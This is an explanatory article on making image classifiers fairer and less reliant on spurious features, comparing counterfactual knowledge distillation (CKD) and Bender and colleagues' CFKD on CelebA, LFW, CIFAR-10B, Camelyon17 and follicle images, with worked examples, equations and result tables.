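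It isn't certain that pairing makes DEO worse. Over four training runs, the ordinary network's DEO on CelebA had a standard deviation of 5.57 points, which is larger than the increase seen with pairing. The test set also has only 180 blond men, so a changed prediction for one of them moves DEO by more than half a point. The results do show that pairing removed three quarters of the changed predictions without reducing the gap between women and men.

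### Why earlier theory suggested otherwise

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, worked out when a classifier that ignores the sensitive attribute must also satisfy equalized odds, and vice versa. A classifier that ignores the attribute uses only the parts of the input that the attribute does not affect. The two properties coincide if those parts are related to the attribute only through the true label. Among people with the same label, those parts are then unrelated to the attribute, so the predictions cannot differ systematically between groups.

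The condition is hard to meet even in tabular data. Anthis and Veitch biased an income data set in three ways and built a counterfactually fair predictor for each version. The gap in equalized odds was 0.2 percentage points when selection into the data depended on the labels, 7.9 points when it depended on the predictors, and 9.1 points when the labels were mismeasured. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity* (2024) makes a similar point about demographic parity, another group measure, which coincides with counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions.

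Anthis and Veitch also assume that nothing else in the model causes the sensitive attribute or shares a cause with it. This assumption is reasonable for a box marked "sex" on a form, but Jung and colleagues argue that it fails for photographs, where the attribute is a set of visible characteristics. For example, a beard and short hair can both follow from the same grooming customs. Hair length is then connected to the sensitive attribute by an open path that bypasses hair colour, so the guarantee no longer applies.

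### How large the gap can get

Theorem 4.1 in Jung and colleagues' paper puts a limit on the damage. Call the third attribute G (hair length, say), and assume that the sensitive attribute A does not cause it but is correlated with it. Write X_Y for the part of the image that shows the target and X_G for the part that shows G. For any counterfactually fair classifier:

| P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = y′ | A = 1, Y = y) | ≤ Σ P(X_Y | Y = y) · max d(X_G, X_G′), summed over X_Y

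d(X_G, X_G′) = | P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G) − P(Ŷ = y′ | X_Y, X_G′) |

The left side is the gap that DEO measures. The right side is the largest change in predictions that altering hair length alone could produce, averaged over the different ways people's hair colour looks.

In the proof, the classifier ignores the visible sex characteristics, so its predictions depend only on X_Y (hair colour) and X_G (hair length). Among people with the same true label, the diagram makes X_Y independent of sex, so any gap between women's and men's average predictions must come from differences in hair length. We can therefore pair each woman with a man of the same label whose hair colour looks the same. The gap is the average difference in prediction across these pairs, so it can't exceed the largest difference within a pair.

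Suppose that 80% of blond women and 20% of blond men have long hair, and that a classifier labels 90% of long-haired blond people "blond" but only 50% of short-haired ones, regardless of sex. It would then correctly label 82% of the blond women but only 58% of the blond men.

- Blond women: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% labelled correctly
- Blond men: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58% labelled correctly

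Editing a person's sex doesn't change their hair length, so no prediction changes and CD is zero, yet the gap between the sexes is 24 points. The theorem's limit is 90 − 50 = 40 points, which the gap would reach only if every blond woman had long hair and every blond man had short hair. With two hair lengths, the gap equals the difference between the sexes in how common long hair is (60 points) times the effect of hair length on the prediction (40 points), which is 24 points. A classifier can therefore treat the groups equally if it stops using hair length or if hair length is no longer correlated with sex.

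The second step of the proof assumes that, among people labelled "blond", hair colour does not differ between women and men. This may not hold, because the label covers everything from platinum to dark blond. If blond women in the photographs had brighter hair than blond men, perhaps because more of them dye it, a classifier that used only hair colour would still recognise a larger share of the women as blond.

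Equal treatment of groups also doesn't show that a classifier ignores sex. If the classifier above were changed to be 24 points less likely to label someone "blond" when the person looks female, it would recognise 58% of both blond women and blond men. The gap among blond people would be gone, but editing a person's sex would change the probability of the label by 24 points. Anthis and Veitch's faithfulness assumption rules out this kind of exact cancellation. Jung and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for CelebA and LFW, because methods aimed at group fairness had what they describe as a minimal impact on CD. That description fits LFW, where MFD reduced CD only from 18.06% to 16.07%, but on CelebA MFD cut CD by more than half, to 4.61%.

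### Why blocking one cue can strengthen another

The 1,000 invented faces in the opening example show why pairing might push a network towards using hair length. In that example, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had long hair, whatever its colour. If a network can use sex, also using length doesn't make it more accurate. If it can't use sex, length is a good substitute, because labelling everyone with long hair "blond" and everyone else "not blond" is correct for 868 of the 1,000 people. This rule has a CD of zero and a DEO of 80 points.

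In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks favoured simple cues such as colour and ethnicity. Jung and colleagues draw on that work to argue that a network which has lost one shortcut will rely more on the next.

To test this on CelebA, the researchers took 160 photographs, 40 from each group, and painted rough strokes where hair should be added or removed. SDEdit, another diffusion tool, turned the strokes into realistic hair or background. Changing the hair length altered 15.27% of the ordinary network's predictions and 20.37% of the paired network's. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it amounts to only about nine of the 160 photographs.

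Independent evidence suggests that hair length affects face classifiers. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) varied one attribute at a time in generated faces and found more errors on women with shorter hair, but almost no effect of hair length for men. In the real photographs used for comparison, hair length and skin tone were so strongly correlated that observation alone could not have separated their effects.

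Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains somewhat differently what happens when training neutralises one shortcut and leaves others in place. In Alavi's simplified model, each cue adds evidence for or against a label. For a short-haired blond woman, hair colour and feminine features both favour "blond", while short hair counts against it. Once the network stops using feminine features, short hair may be enough to change its answer to "not blond", even if the network gives hair length no more weight than before. So the rise from 15.27% to 20.37% does not prove that the paired network learned to give hair length more weight.

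Alavi observed this effect in photographs of birds with two misleading cues, the background and a watermark. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, but raised worst-group accuracy across all combinations of the two cues from 66.5% to 93.4%. In the model, neutralising a cue can hurt some groups but never the group with the lowest accuracy. By that reasoning, pairing should have helped short-haired blond men, whose sex and hair length both mislead the classifier, and DEO should have fallen.

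The quality of the edits may be one reason it didn't. Jung and colleagues' annotators rejected 68% of the CelebA test edits, some because the edit had altered the target, but the edited training images were not filtered. Training on a face that is no longer blond but is still labelled "blond" makes the network rely less on hair colour. Alavi tested this kind of error by pasting in a bird of the wrong type and keeping the old label. When 5% of the edits had this fault and the watermark was still uncovered, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

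Poor edits are unlikely to be the full explanation. Pairing also raised DEO from 27.46 to 33.23 points on a synthetic data set where every edit is perfect, although results varied a lot between runs. Alavi's model assumes that the shortcuts are independent of one another once the label is known, but sex and hair length are not, so a network could shift weight from one to the other.

### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

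To solve this, Jung and colleagues keep the pairing but also train the student on what the two versions of a photograph should agree on. They call their method Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CKD). A different method with the same name, abbreviated CFKD, uses a judge to give feedback on edited images, which CKD does not.

It begins with a teacher trained in the ordinary way. For each training photograph x and its edited copy x′, the method averages the teacher's two responses:

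t = ½ · ( f_T(x) + f_T(x′) )

The student then has to produce this average for both versions:

L_CKD = (1/2N) · Σ ( ‖ f(x) − t ‖² + ‖ f(x′) − t ‖² )

Total loss = cross-entropy on the true labels + μ · L_CKD + λ · L_CP

The weights μ and λ set the strength of the two penalties, and λ can be zero. On LFW, f stands for the raw class scores, while on CelebA it stands for the features just before the last layer.

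Suppose the teacher's score for "blond" adds 2 for blond hair, 1 for long hair, and 3 for looking female or −3 for looking male. A long-haired blond woman scores 2 + 1 + 3 = 6, and a copy of her image edited to look male scores 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The average is 3, which comes only from hair colour and length because the contributions of sex cancel. A real network's score won't be such a simple sum, and an imperfect edit will leave some of the bias behind.

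Averaging does not remove the 1 point for long hair, so the choice of teacher matters. Jung and colleagues chose an ordinary network, which seems wrong at first because it relies heavily on sex. But averaging removes the effect of sex, and a network that uses sex is likely to rely less on hair length. A network trained by pairing no longer uses sex and may rely on hair length instead, and it would pass that reliance on to the student.

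A little algebra shows how the loss combines distillation with pairing. For each photograph:

½ · ( ‖ f(x) − t ‖² + ‖ f(x′) − t ‖² ) = ‖ ½(f(x) + f(x′)) − t ‖² + ¼ · ‖ f(x) − f(x′) ‖²

The first term on the right pulls the student's average response towards the teacher's, and the second is a quarter of the pairing penalty. So CKD always includes some of the pairing penalty, and the optional third part of the loss only adds more of it.

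The averaged target has precedents. One is the MFD paper's preliminary experiment with colour and grey copies, although the teacher there was already unbiased. Anthis and Veitch do something similar with tabular data. They average an ordinary model's predictions over both values of the protected attribute, and prove that the result is counterfactually fair if the link between attribute and target is purely spurious.

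### How much depends on the teacher

The cleanest test of the argument used CIFAR-10B, a synthetic data set that Jung and colleagues made by merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two. The sensitive attribute is random noise, added to 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other. A change in contrast stands in for hair length. A parameter α sets how often the noise and the contrast change go together, from 0.5 (no correlation) to 0.9. Because a program adds both effects, the counterfactual images are exact, and making them doesn't require a diffusion model.

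The table covers CKD students trained from four different teachers, with α at 0.8. The second column gives the share of the teacher's predictions that changed when the contrast changed, and the last column gives the same share for the student.

| Teacher | Teacher's reliance on contrast (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Student CD (%) | Student DEO (points) | Student's reliance on contrast (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
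| Trained by pairing | 41.46 | 76.15 | 3.59 | 12.65 | 18.08 |
| Ordinary training | 21.38 | 78.49 | 2.85 | 7.30 | 11.66 |
| Trained by CKD | 11.66 | 78.39 | 2.33 | 4.89 | 5.30 |
| Ordinary training on data with α = 0.5 | 10.81 | 77.17 | 2.79 | 4.01 | 4.67 |

Students treated groups more equally when their teachers relied less on contrast, while CD barely changed. This supports the theorem better than any result from the face experiments, because only the teacher changed.

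Each student also relied on contrast about half as much as its own teacher, which copying the teacher's robustness would not explain. Even with the worst teacher, the student's DEO was 12.65 points, compared with 33.23 for pairing alone. Some of the benefit evidently comes from another part of the training.

Ordinary networks relied less on contrast than paired networks did only when α was above 0.7, so an ordinary teacher may have no advantage if the third attribute is only weakly correlated with the sensitive one.

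On faces, a teacher trained by pairing did clearly worse than an ordinary teacher. Its students had a DEO of 34.49 points on CelebA and 9.26 on LFW, compared with 13.23 and 1.88 for the ordinary teacher's students. The LFW result was also worse than ordinary training. Using the CKD student as the teacher for another round made little difference, with a DEO of 14.37 on CelebA and 1.48 on LFW.

### What CKD gained and what it cost

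The table compares the main alternatives. "Reweighting" gives more weight to under-represented combinations of target and sex. "Repeated reweighting" retrains the network several times and adjusts these weights each time according to how unfair the network still is. MFD pulls the features of each group towards a teacher's pooled features. Every entry is an average over four runs.

| DEO (points) / CD (%) / accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10B | CelebA, blond hair | LFW, smiling |
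|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.46 / 17.90 / 78.01 | 47.10 / 10.26 / 95.53 | 7.66 / 18.06 / 90.85 |
| Pairing (CP) | 33.23 / 2.05 / 75.26 | 51.01 / 2.53 / 94.10 | 8.74 / 9.20 / 89.77 |
| Reweighting | 18.94 / 12.15 / 76.53 | 24.21 / 5.50 / 95.16 | 6.92 / 18.68 / 90.87 |
| Repeated reweighting + pairing | 12.45 / 3.02 / 76.88 | 22.78 / 4.72 / 95.12 | 3.02 / 8.33 / 89.92 |
| MFD | 15.39 / 12.24 / 76.84 | 19.00 / 4.61 / 94.37 | 2.15 / 16.07 / 90.47 |
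| MFD + edited training images | 14.79 / 11.16 / 77.10 | 14.36 / 3.87 / 93.78 | 2.47 / 19.36 / 89.90 |
| MFD + pairing | 13.17 / 10.01 / 76.67 | 23.31 / 3.47 / 93.81 | 1.90 / 15.15 / 89.39 |
| Standard distillation + pairing | 16.54 / 2.40 / 79.18 | 33.98 / 4.40 / 93.95 | 3.76 / 8.78 / 89.11 |
| CKD with λ = 0 | 11.23 / 8.59 / 76.32 | 14.11 / 4.31 / 94.12 | 2.64 / 12.42 / 90.76 |
| CKD | 7.30 / 2.85 / 78.49 | 13.23 / 4.44 / 93.08 | 1.88 / 7.94 / 89.26 |

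CKD has the lowest DEO on all three data sets and also substantially lowers CD. Its improvement over ordinary training is far larger than the variation between runs. In the hair-length test, 10.85% of CKD's predictions changed, compared with 15.27% for the ordinary network it was distilled from.

On real faces, these gains came with lower accuracy, which fell by 2.45 points on CelebA and 1.59 on LFW. Accuracy rose only on CIFAR-10B, by half a point. The CelebA drop means about 490 more mistakes on 19,962 test photographs, only 180 of which show blond men. DEO would fall if CKD recognised more blond men or fewer blond women. Jung and colleagues do not publish worst-group accuracy, so how much each contributed is unknown.

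CKD's lead over MFD on DEO is also too small to matter much. On CelebA, MFD with edited images added to its training set had a DEO of 14.36 points, with a standard deviation of 4.39, and was 0.70 points more accurate than CKD. On LFW, MFD with pairing had a DEO of 1.90 points, compared with 1.88 for CKD. CKD stands out on LFW for combining a low DEO with a low CD. MFD with pairing changed its prediction for 15.15% of the edited LFW faces, nearly twice as many as CKD.

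The published setting (μ = 7) may understate how well CKD performs on CelebA. With a weaker distillation penalty (μ = 0.1), CKD had an accuracy of 94.13%, a DEO of 14.45 points and a CD of 3.03%, which is slightly better than MFD with edited images on two measures and practically equal on the third. Repeated reweighting with pairing may suit someone who cares most about accuracy, since it lost only 0.41 points of accuracy and still halved DEO.

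The comparison with standard distillation plus pairing, which doesn't average the teacher's outputs over the two versions of the photograph, is the best evidence that the averaged target matters. Its DEO was more than twice CKD's on CelebA and twice CKD's on LFW. On CelebA, the methods also differ in what they copy, since CKD copies features there instead of outputs.

On the edited CelebA-CF faces, the ordinary network had the lowest DEO, at 15.92 points, compared with 21.86 for CKD and 62.82 for pairing, but this may not mean it was the fairest. Most of the edited men still have the original woman's hairstyle. Looking male counts against "blond" while long hair counts in favour, so the two biases can partly offset each other. The paired network responds almost identically to originals and edits, so its usual gap reappears with the sexes reversed. Accuracy on the edited faces was 77.22% for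 the ordinary network, 75.21% for pairing and 90.08% for CKD. This was the only result on faces where CKD was far more accurate than ordinary training.

### Small tests and imperfect edits

A CD of 4.44% on 230 photographs is about ten changed predictions, and pairing's 2.53% is about six. Sampling error alone could explain that difference, but not the drop from the ordinary network's 24. The standard deviations over four runs understate the uncertainty because every run used the same 230 photographs.

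CD also doesn't show which way a prediction changes. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes two rates, one for predictions that switch from negative to positive and one for the reverse. For blond hair, these rates would show whether changing women into men mostly removes the label "blond".

Many of the women in CelebA wear make-up, and InstructPix2Pix tends to remove it when turning a woman into a man. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that make-up is not a sex characteristic, but they told the annotators to accept changes to it because many pairs would otherwise have failed for that reason alone. A classifier that uses lipstick to predict blond hair will therefore have a higher CD, just as if it used sex. *CAD-VAE* (2025) reports a similar effect in its own model, which automatically adds make-up to female faces and a moustache to male ones.

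Newer edited test sets come with tighter checks. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) compares the images in each of 480 pairs and finds an average pixel difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. The small difference outside shows that clothes and background stayed largely the same. The check would not catch a change in make-up, which is inside the face.

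Flawed edits in the training set make CKD less effective, but it still does better than ordinary training. On CIFAR-10B, Jung and colleagues deliberately spoiled some of the counterfactual images. They left half of these almost unchanged and altered the target as well as the sensitive attribute in the other half. DEO rose from 7.30 points to 11.41 with 20% spoiled and to 14.94 with 60% spoiled, still well below the 27.46 of ordinary training. CD stayed at about 3%. Better editing could therefore improve the results on faces.

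Alavi's attempt on CelebA went worse. The system proposes its own edits from the classifier's mistakes and correctly identified gender as the shortcut, but the generated edits were not good enough to fix the problem. An automatic check discarded the direct gender edit in one run and every edit in the other two. Worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, compared with 44.8% for ordinary training.

### Is hair length really separate from sex?

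Jung and colleagues treat sex as binary and define it by visible biological traits. They concede that this leaves out much of the variation and ask others not to use the data sets to sort people by gender. They also show example edits of age and skin colour, but all their results on faces concern sex.

They also acknowledge that specifying the true diagram is often infeasible. They first chose hair length by intuition. To choose more systematically, they then trained a simple classifier on the paired network's features to see which other attributes it could recover. It identified hair length with 64.93% accuracy, bangs with 68.07% and hats with 72.63%. All three correlate strongly with sex in CelebA-CF, so hair length was only one of several candidates, and the classifier identified the other two more accurately.

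*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) raises a deeper objection about the arrow missing from the diagram. It argues that sex can't be treated as a separate cause that someone could switch while everything else stays fixed. On this view, some features are part of what sex is as a social category, so their relation to sex is constitutive, not causal. If long hair is part of what it means to be seen as a woman, an edit that turns a woman into a man and keeps her long hair is incomplete.

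That would change what the main result means. In the invented example, a complete edit would change the hair length too, and the classifier would fail the counterfactual test as well as the group test. Jung and colleagues avoid this by restricting the attribute to features such as beards and jawlines, which do not affect hair length. Their argument holds under that definition, but a low CD then means only that a classifier ignores those features. The classifier may still respond to much of what leads people to see someone as a woman or a man.

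## Can feedback on edited images stop a classifier using the wrong feature?

CKD works only if someone names the sensitive attribute in advance, so that software can edit it in every training photograph. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced CFKD, which doesn't need the attribute to be named. Software edits a photograph in whatever way changes the classifier's answer, and a teacher judges whether the answer should have changed. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Researchers use the name for any classifier that gets right answers from the wrong features.

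The idea came from toxicology. To test whether a chemical harms fertility, laboratories count primordial and growing follicles separately in rats' ovaries. Pathologists tell them apart by the granulosa cells around the egg, which form one layer in a primordial follicle and several in a growing one. Bender and colleagues had a network that did this accurately, but heat maps of the pixels behind its predictions didn't reveal how. They trained a classifier on the same follicles and had software edit the images until the classifier's answer changed. To turn a "primordial" follicle into a "growing" one, the software made it bigger instead of adding cells. The classifier was relying on size, which is hard to see on a heat map because size isn't located in particular pixels.

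### One photograph through the loop

Take a photograph of a blond woman that a classifier labels "blond". The software has to edit it until the answer becomes "not blond". Changing the pixels directly usually produces faint speckle that fools the network and means nothing to a person. The software therefore works through a generative model g, which turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and adjusts the numbers instead:

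x′ = g(z′), where z′ moves step by step in the direction that raises the classifier's score for "not blond"

In the 2023 version, the search for an edit continues until the classifier is 80% confident in the new answer. An edit that barely changed the answer would teach the classifier little, and one that pushed its confidence much higher might no longer resemble the original image.

The teacher then compares the two pictures. If the hair is now dark, the target has changed and the classifier was right to change its answer. If the hair is still blond but the face now looks like a man's, the target hasn't changed and the classifier was wrong to change its answer. This edited picture joins the training set under its correct label, "blond", and the classifier trains again. On CelebA, Bender and colleagues edited 500 photographs per round and ran up to five rounds, or twelve when the bias was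 strongest.

The failed edit in this example is a new picture of a blond man, a group with only 20 members among the thousand faces. Group DRO and DFR, by contrast, can only give more weight to those 20 men. Similarly, editing a dark-haired man to look like a woman produces a new example of a woman who isn't blond. But if an edit changes both hair and sex, the blond woman becomes a dark-haired man. That group is already common, so the picture doesn't help the classifier tell the two features apart.

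CFKD uses "counterfactual" differently from a structural causal model. Its counterfactual is a small edit that flips one classifier's prediction, and no causal diagram determines what else should change with it. CFKD relies on the teacher's judgement instead. The teacher also catches edits that accidentally altered the target, a fault that affected CKD's unfiltered training images.

### Which edits to keep

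The 2023 algorithm kept every edit, with the new label if the target had changed and the old label if it hadn't. The extended study, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), describes this step inconsistently. Its main text still adds both kinds of edit to the training set, but its algorithm box and its definition of the automatic teacher used in most of the experiments add only the edits that left the target unchanged.

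The difference may be small when the goal is to remove a spurious feature. The classifier already labels a successfully edited picture correctly, since darkening the hair changed its answer, and it gets a failed edit wrong.

Successful edits should help more when one class is scarce, because they turn plentiful images into new examples of the scarce class. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, kept every edit for this purpose. With 100 images in the smaller class and 1,000 in the larger, CFKD raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 77.6% to 89.6% for recognising smiles and from 80.1% to 88.1% for recognising sex. It made no difference on tissue images with 200 in the smaller class and 6,000 in the larger. We can conclude little about fairness from these results, because sex was a target to recognise rather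 than a feature to ignore.

### Who can be the teacher

A human teacher sees each original beside its edit on a web page and clicks one of two buttons. To save time, an expert can instead draw a box around each cluster of bad edits on a map that places similar edits close together. This requires knowing what blond hair or a growing follicle looks like, but not how the classifier works.

Most of the experiments use an oracle, a second network trained on data without the bias. The oracle makes large experiments easy to run and repeat, but it isn't a realistic teacher. Bender and colleagues conceded in 2023 that anyone with such data should train the classifier on it directly.

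A mask teacher doesn't need a second network. Someone marks the part of the image that determines the label, and a formula checks where the edit made its changes:

score = ⟨ |x − x′|, M ⟩, with M = 1 inside the marked region and −1 outside it

A positive score means most of the change fell inside the region, so the edit probably changed the target. Finally, a random teacher keeps or discards each edit with equal probability, which tests whether the extra images help by themselves.

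In 2025 Bender and colleagues compared the four teachers on synthetic pictures of a small square against a plain background, where the square's brightness is the target and the background's brightness is the spurious feature. After one round, the oracle had improved the classifier most, and the human and the mask had also clearly helped. The random teacher reduced its accuracy to chance. We'd expect this because a random teacher also keeps edits in which the square really changed and gives them the old label, so the classifier learns to ignore the square.

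The evidence for human teachers is limited. In the 2023 experiments, human and oracle feedback gave similar results on CelebA faces whose overall brightness had been altered to match the hair label. On the follicle images, after three rounds of human feedback on 100 edits each, the software altered the follicle's granulosa cells instead of its size, but there was no accuracy figure. None of these studies measured how well human feedback stops a classifier from relying on a person's sex.

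### Choosing a model without unbiased test data

Accuracy on biased validation images is a poor guide to when to stop, so CFKD uses feedback accuracy instead:

feedback accuracy = edits the teacher accepts as real changes of the target / all edits made from the validation images

The sex rule from the opening example has 96% accuracy on biased data. But the only way to change its answer is to change the person's sex, so its feedback accuracy would be zero. In the 2023 brightness experiment, feedback accuracy and accuracy on balanced test data rose together, while validation accuracy fell.

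Feedback accuracy covers only the features that the editing software can change. If the software can't alter a beard convincingly, for example, a classifier could rely on beards and still score highly.

### In what sense is this distillation?

Hinton's student copies a teacher's probabilities, and MFD's student matches a teacher's features. A CFKD student receives neither. The teacher gives one yes-or-no judgement per edit, which becomes an ordinary label, and the student minimises the ordinary classification error on a larger training set:

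L = average of H(label, student's prediction) over the original images and the edits kept

Bender and colleagues call the method distillation because, if the loop ran for long enough, the student's decisions should match the teacher's more and more closely, and feedback accuracy should approach 1. By that standard, learning from any expert's labels would count as distillation.

CFKD differs from ordinary labelling in its choice of images. Labelling an unedited photograph of a blond woman "blond" doesn't show whether her hair or her face determines the label. If a copy edited to look male is also labelled "blond", that shows the hair determines it. The software makes this copy because the classifier has confused the two features. So the images convey the teacher's causal knowledge to the student as much as the labels do.

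Feedback on edited images works only if the teacher's own judgement is free of the bias. It is easy to tell whether hair is still blond. But with a target such as CelebA's "Attractive" label, a biased teacher could accept an edit that changes the person's sex as a real change in attractiveness, and the classifier would keep that bias.

### Results on five kinds of image

The main comparison covers the squares, two tasks on CelebA faces and two kinds of tissue image. In the smiling task, Bender and colleagues pasted a copyright tag onto each photograph and varied its opacity depending on whether the person was smiling. In the blond-hair task, the spurious feature is sex, the only sensitive attribute in the five tasks.

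Camelyon17 consists of small patches from microscope slides, and the classifier has to detect whether the centre of each patch contains cancer cells. The spurious feature is the hospital, whose scanner and staining process leave traces in the image. The follicle data set has 1,507 images: 776 small primordial follicles, 459 large growing ones, 155 large primordial ones and 117 small growing ones. A classifier that used only size would get 82% of these right but have an average group accuracy (AGA) of 50%.

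On the other four data sets, Bender and colleagues used 1,000 images and set the correlation between the target and the spurious feature to 0.96. If both are evenly split yes-or-no features, they match in 98% of images, which leaves about 20 counterexamples. The follicle images have a much weaker natural correlation of about 0.62.

All figures in the table are AGA. "Random edits" uses a diffusion model to add variations of the training images, without regard to the classifier's mistakes. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the direction in a network's features that corresponds to the spurious feature. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

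| AGA (%) | No correction | Random edits | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | CFKD's lead over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 | 15.9 |
| Smiling, planted tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 56.3 | 53.0 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 10.9 |
| Blond hair, sex | 72.7 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 1.6 |
| Camelyon17, hospital | 55.3 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | −2.6 |
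| Follicles, size | 65.9 | 65.9 | 79.2 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 4.1 |

CFKD improves every classifier, by between 6.4 and 43.4 points. Its lead over the next best method is large only where researchers added the spurious feature to the images. On blond-hair classification, it is 1.6 points ahead of DFR, which retrains only the last layer. If the test set had 1,000 faces, as in later work with the same protocol, that lead is 16 photographs. The published table doesn't include variation between runs, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

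The blond-hair result is also weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. An AGA of 79.1% could come from about 79% accuracy in each of the four groups, with a DEO close to zero, or from 99.1% in both common groups and 59.1% in both rare ones, with a DEO of 40 points. Bender and colleagues report neither DEO nor CD. Their example edits suggest that the uncorrected classifier was using make-up, because the software first added or removed make-up to change the classifier's answer, and changed the hair colour only after the correction.

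On Camelyon17, CFKD improved UNI, a pathology foundation model (a large network trained on a broad collection of images for reuse in many tasks), far less than it improved a ResNet-18, a small network trained from scratch. UNI's AGA rose by 2.7 points, from 67.9% to 70.6%, when the whole network was fine-tuned, and by 4.6 points, from 70.6% to 75.2%, when only a linear layer on top was trained. The ResNet-18 gained 23.4 points. DFR came within 2.3 points of CFKD in the first UNI setup and 1.6 points in the second. Oddly, the corrected ResNet-18 reached 78.7%, higher than either corrected version of UNI.

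### How much depends on the editing software

The 2025 version makes its edits with a diffusion-based tool called SCE (Smooth Counterfactual Explorer). *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes how SCE smooths the classifier's responses so that the search doesn't end in meaningless speckle, keeps each edit small, and locks regions that an earlier edit changed so that the next one must change something else. With the smoothing turned off, SCE changed the classifier's answer in only about 2% of cases.

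Bender and colleagues swapped SCE for three older diffusion-based tools and kept the rest of CFKD the same. They didn't include the blond-hair task.

| AGA after CFKD (%) | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, planted tag | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE improved all three classifiers. ACE was nearly as good on the smiling task but made no difference to the other two classifiers. Bender and colleagues say that some older tools tend to change features that cover few pixels, which would explain why ACE can change a small copyright tag but not a whole background. DiME and FastDiME made the tissue classifier worse than it was without correction. So a good teacher isn't enough, and CFKD's results on one kind of image are weak evidence about another kind that the software edits less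 well.

### Was the comparison fair?

Bender and colleagues argue that the comparison put CFKD at a disadvantage, because they gave all the rival methods perfect group labels, which real users rarely have and CFKD doesn't need. But CFKD had an oracle trained on an extended data set without the bias, and the rivals had access to neither. A group label records whether, for example, a particular blond person is a man, while the oracle can label any new face, real or edited, as blond or not. The oracle seems more helpful than group labels, especially with only about 20 counterexamples to learn from.

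Two further experiments with squares and smiling faces show what the oracle contributes. In one, the correlation was perfect, so the training data had no counterexamples. CFKD still worked, but DFR and RR-ClArC couldn't run. In the other, there was no correlation to remove, and CFKD still improved the classifier. Bender and colleagues infer that CFKD must also pass on knowledge about other, unknown spurious features. A simpler possibility is that the oracle was a better classifier and the student learned from it, as in ordinary distillation. But the oracle may not fully explain the improvement, because RR-ClArC achieved a similar one without an oracle, though only after an extensive search for settings.

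The published comparisons don't include a student trained on the same 1,000 images by ordinary distillation from the same oracle. If that student did nearly as well as CFKD, the edits would be contributing little. The comparison with a random teacher shows that correct feedback matters, but not how much of the benefit comes from the edits and how much from having a teacher trained on better data.

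The oracle is easier to defend as a substitute for a person. Almost anyone can tell whether an edited face still has blond hair, so human feedback might well match the oracle on that task. Camelyon17 is harder because a pathologist would have to judge computer-generated tissue, and there are no results with human teachers for that dataset. All the CFKD studies described here, including the later re-test by Delzer and Bender, share an author, Sidney Bender.

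### Faster edits that change one thing at a time

SCE makes about one edit every 50 seconds on a high-end graphics processor, so 1,000 edits take around 14 hours. Bender and Morik introduced DiDAE in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (January 2026), replacing SCE's step-by-step search with a single calculation.

It starts from a foundation model, which on faces is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP turns a photograph into a list of numbers z, and a "dictionary" specifies directions in that space, ideally one for each concept, such as blondness or maleness. DiDAE also approximates the classifier's score by a weighted sum w·z, which is positive for one label and negative for the other. To make an edit along direction v, it calculates

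z′ = z − 2 · (w·z / w·v) · v

Multiplying both sides by w gives w·z′ = −w·z, so the approximate score changes sign while z moves in only one direction. A diffusion model then generates a picture from z′, using a second code from the original photograph to preserve details such as the pose. For our blond woman, one direction gives a copy with dark hair and another gives a copy that looks male, so the teacher can judge each change separately.

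Reversing the score exactly can move a feature too far. Suppose the blond woman's score is 6 and each unit moved along the hair direction changes it by 1 point. Changing the score to −6 through hair alone means moving 12 units, which may be far beyond any real hair colour. The extended version of October 2026, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, therefore moves each feature only to the most extreme value found in a set of real images. Some of these edits no longer change the classifier's answer. If the classifier relies about equally on hair and sex, changing one leaves the other still favouring the original label. The system drops edits that don't change the answer before they reach the teacher.

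The October tests measure success by "gain", the share of the distance to a perfect AGA that the correction covers:

gain = (AGA after − AGA before) / (100 − AGA before) × 100

The spurious feature matched the target in 98% of the training images for squares and blond hair, and in all of them for Camelyon17.

| Gain (%) / edits per second | Squares | Blond hair, sex | Camelyon17, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
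| FastDiME | 66.3 / 2.4 | 13.1 / 1.5 | 15.3 / 0.43 |
| SCE | 90.6 / 0.02 | 23.4 / 0.02 | 22.2 / 0.02 |
| DiDAE | 77.0 / 47.8 | 35.5 / 14.3 | 35.0 / 0.35 |

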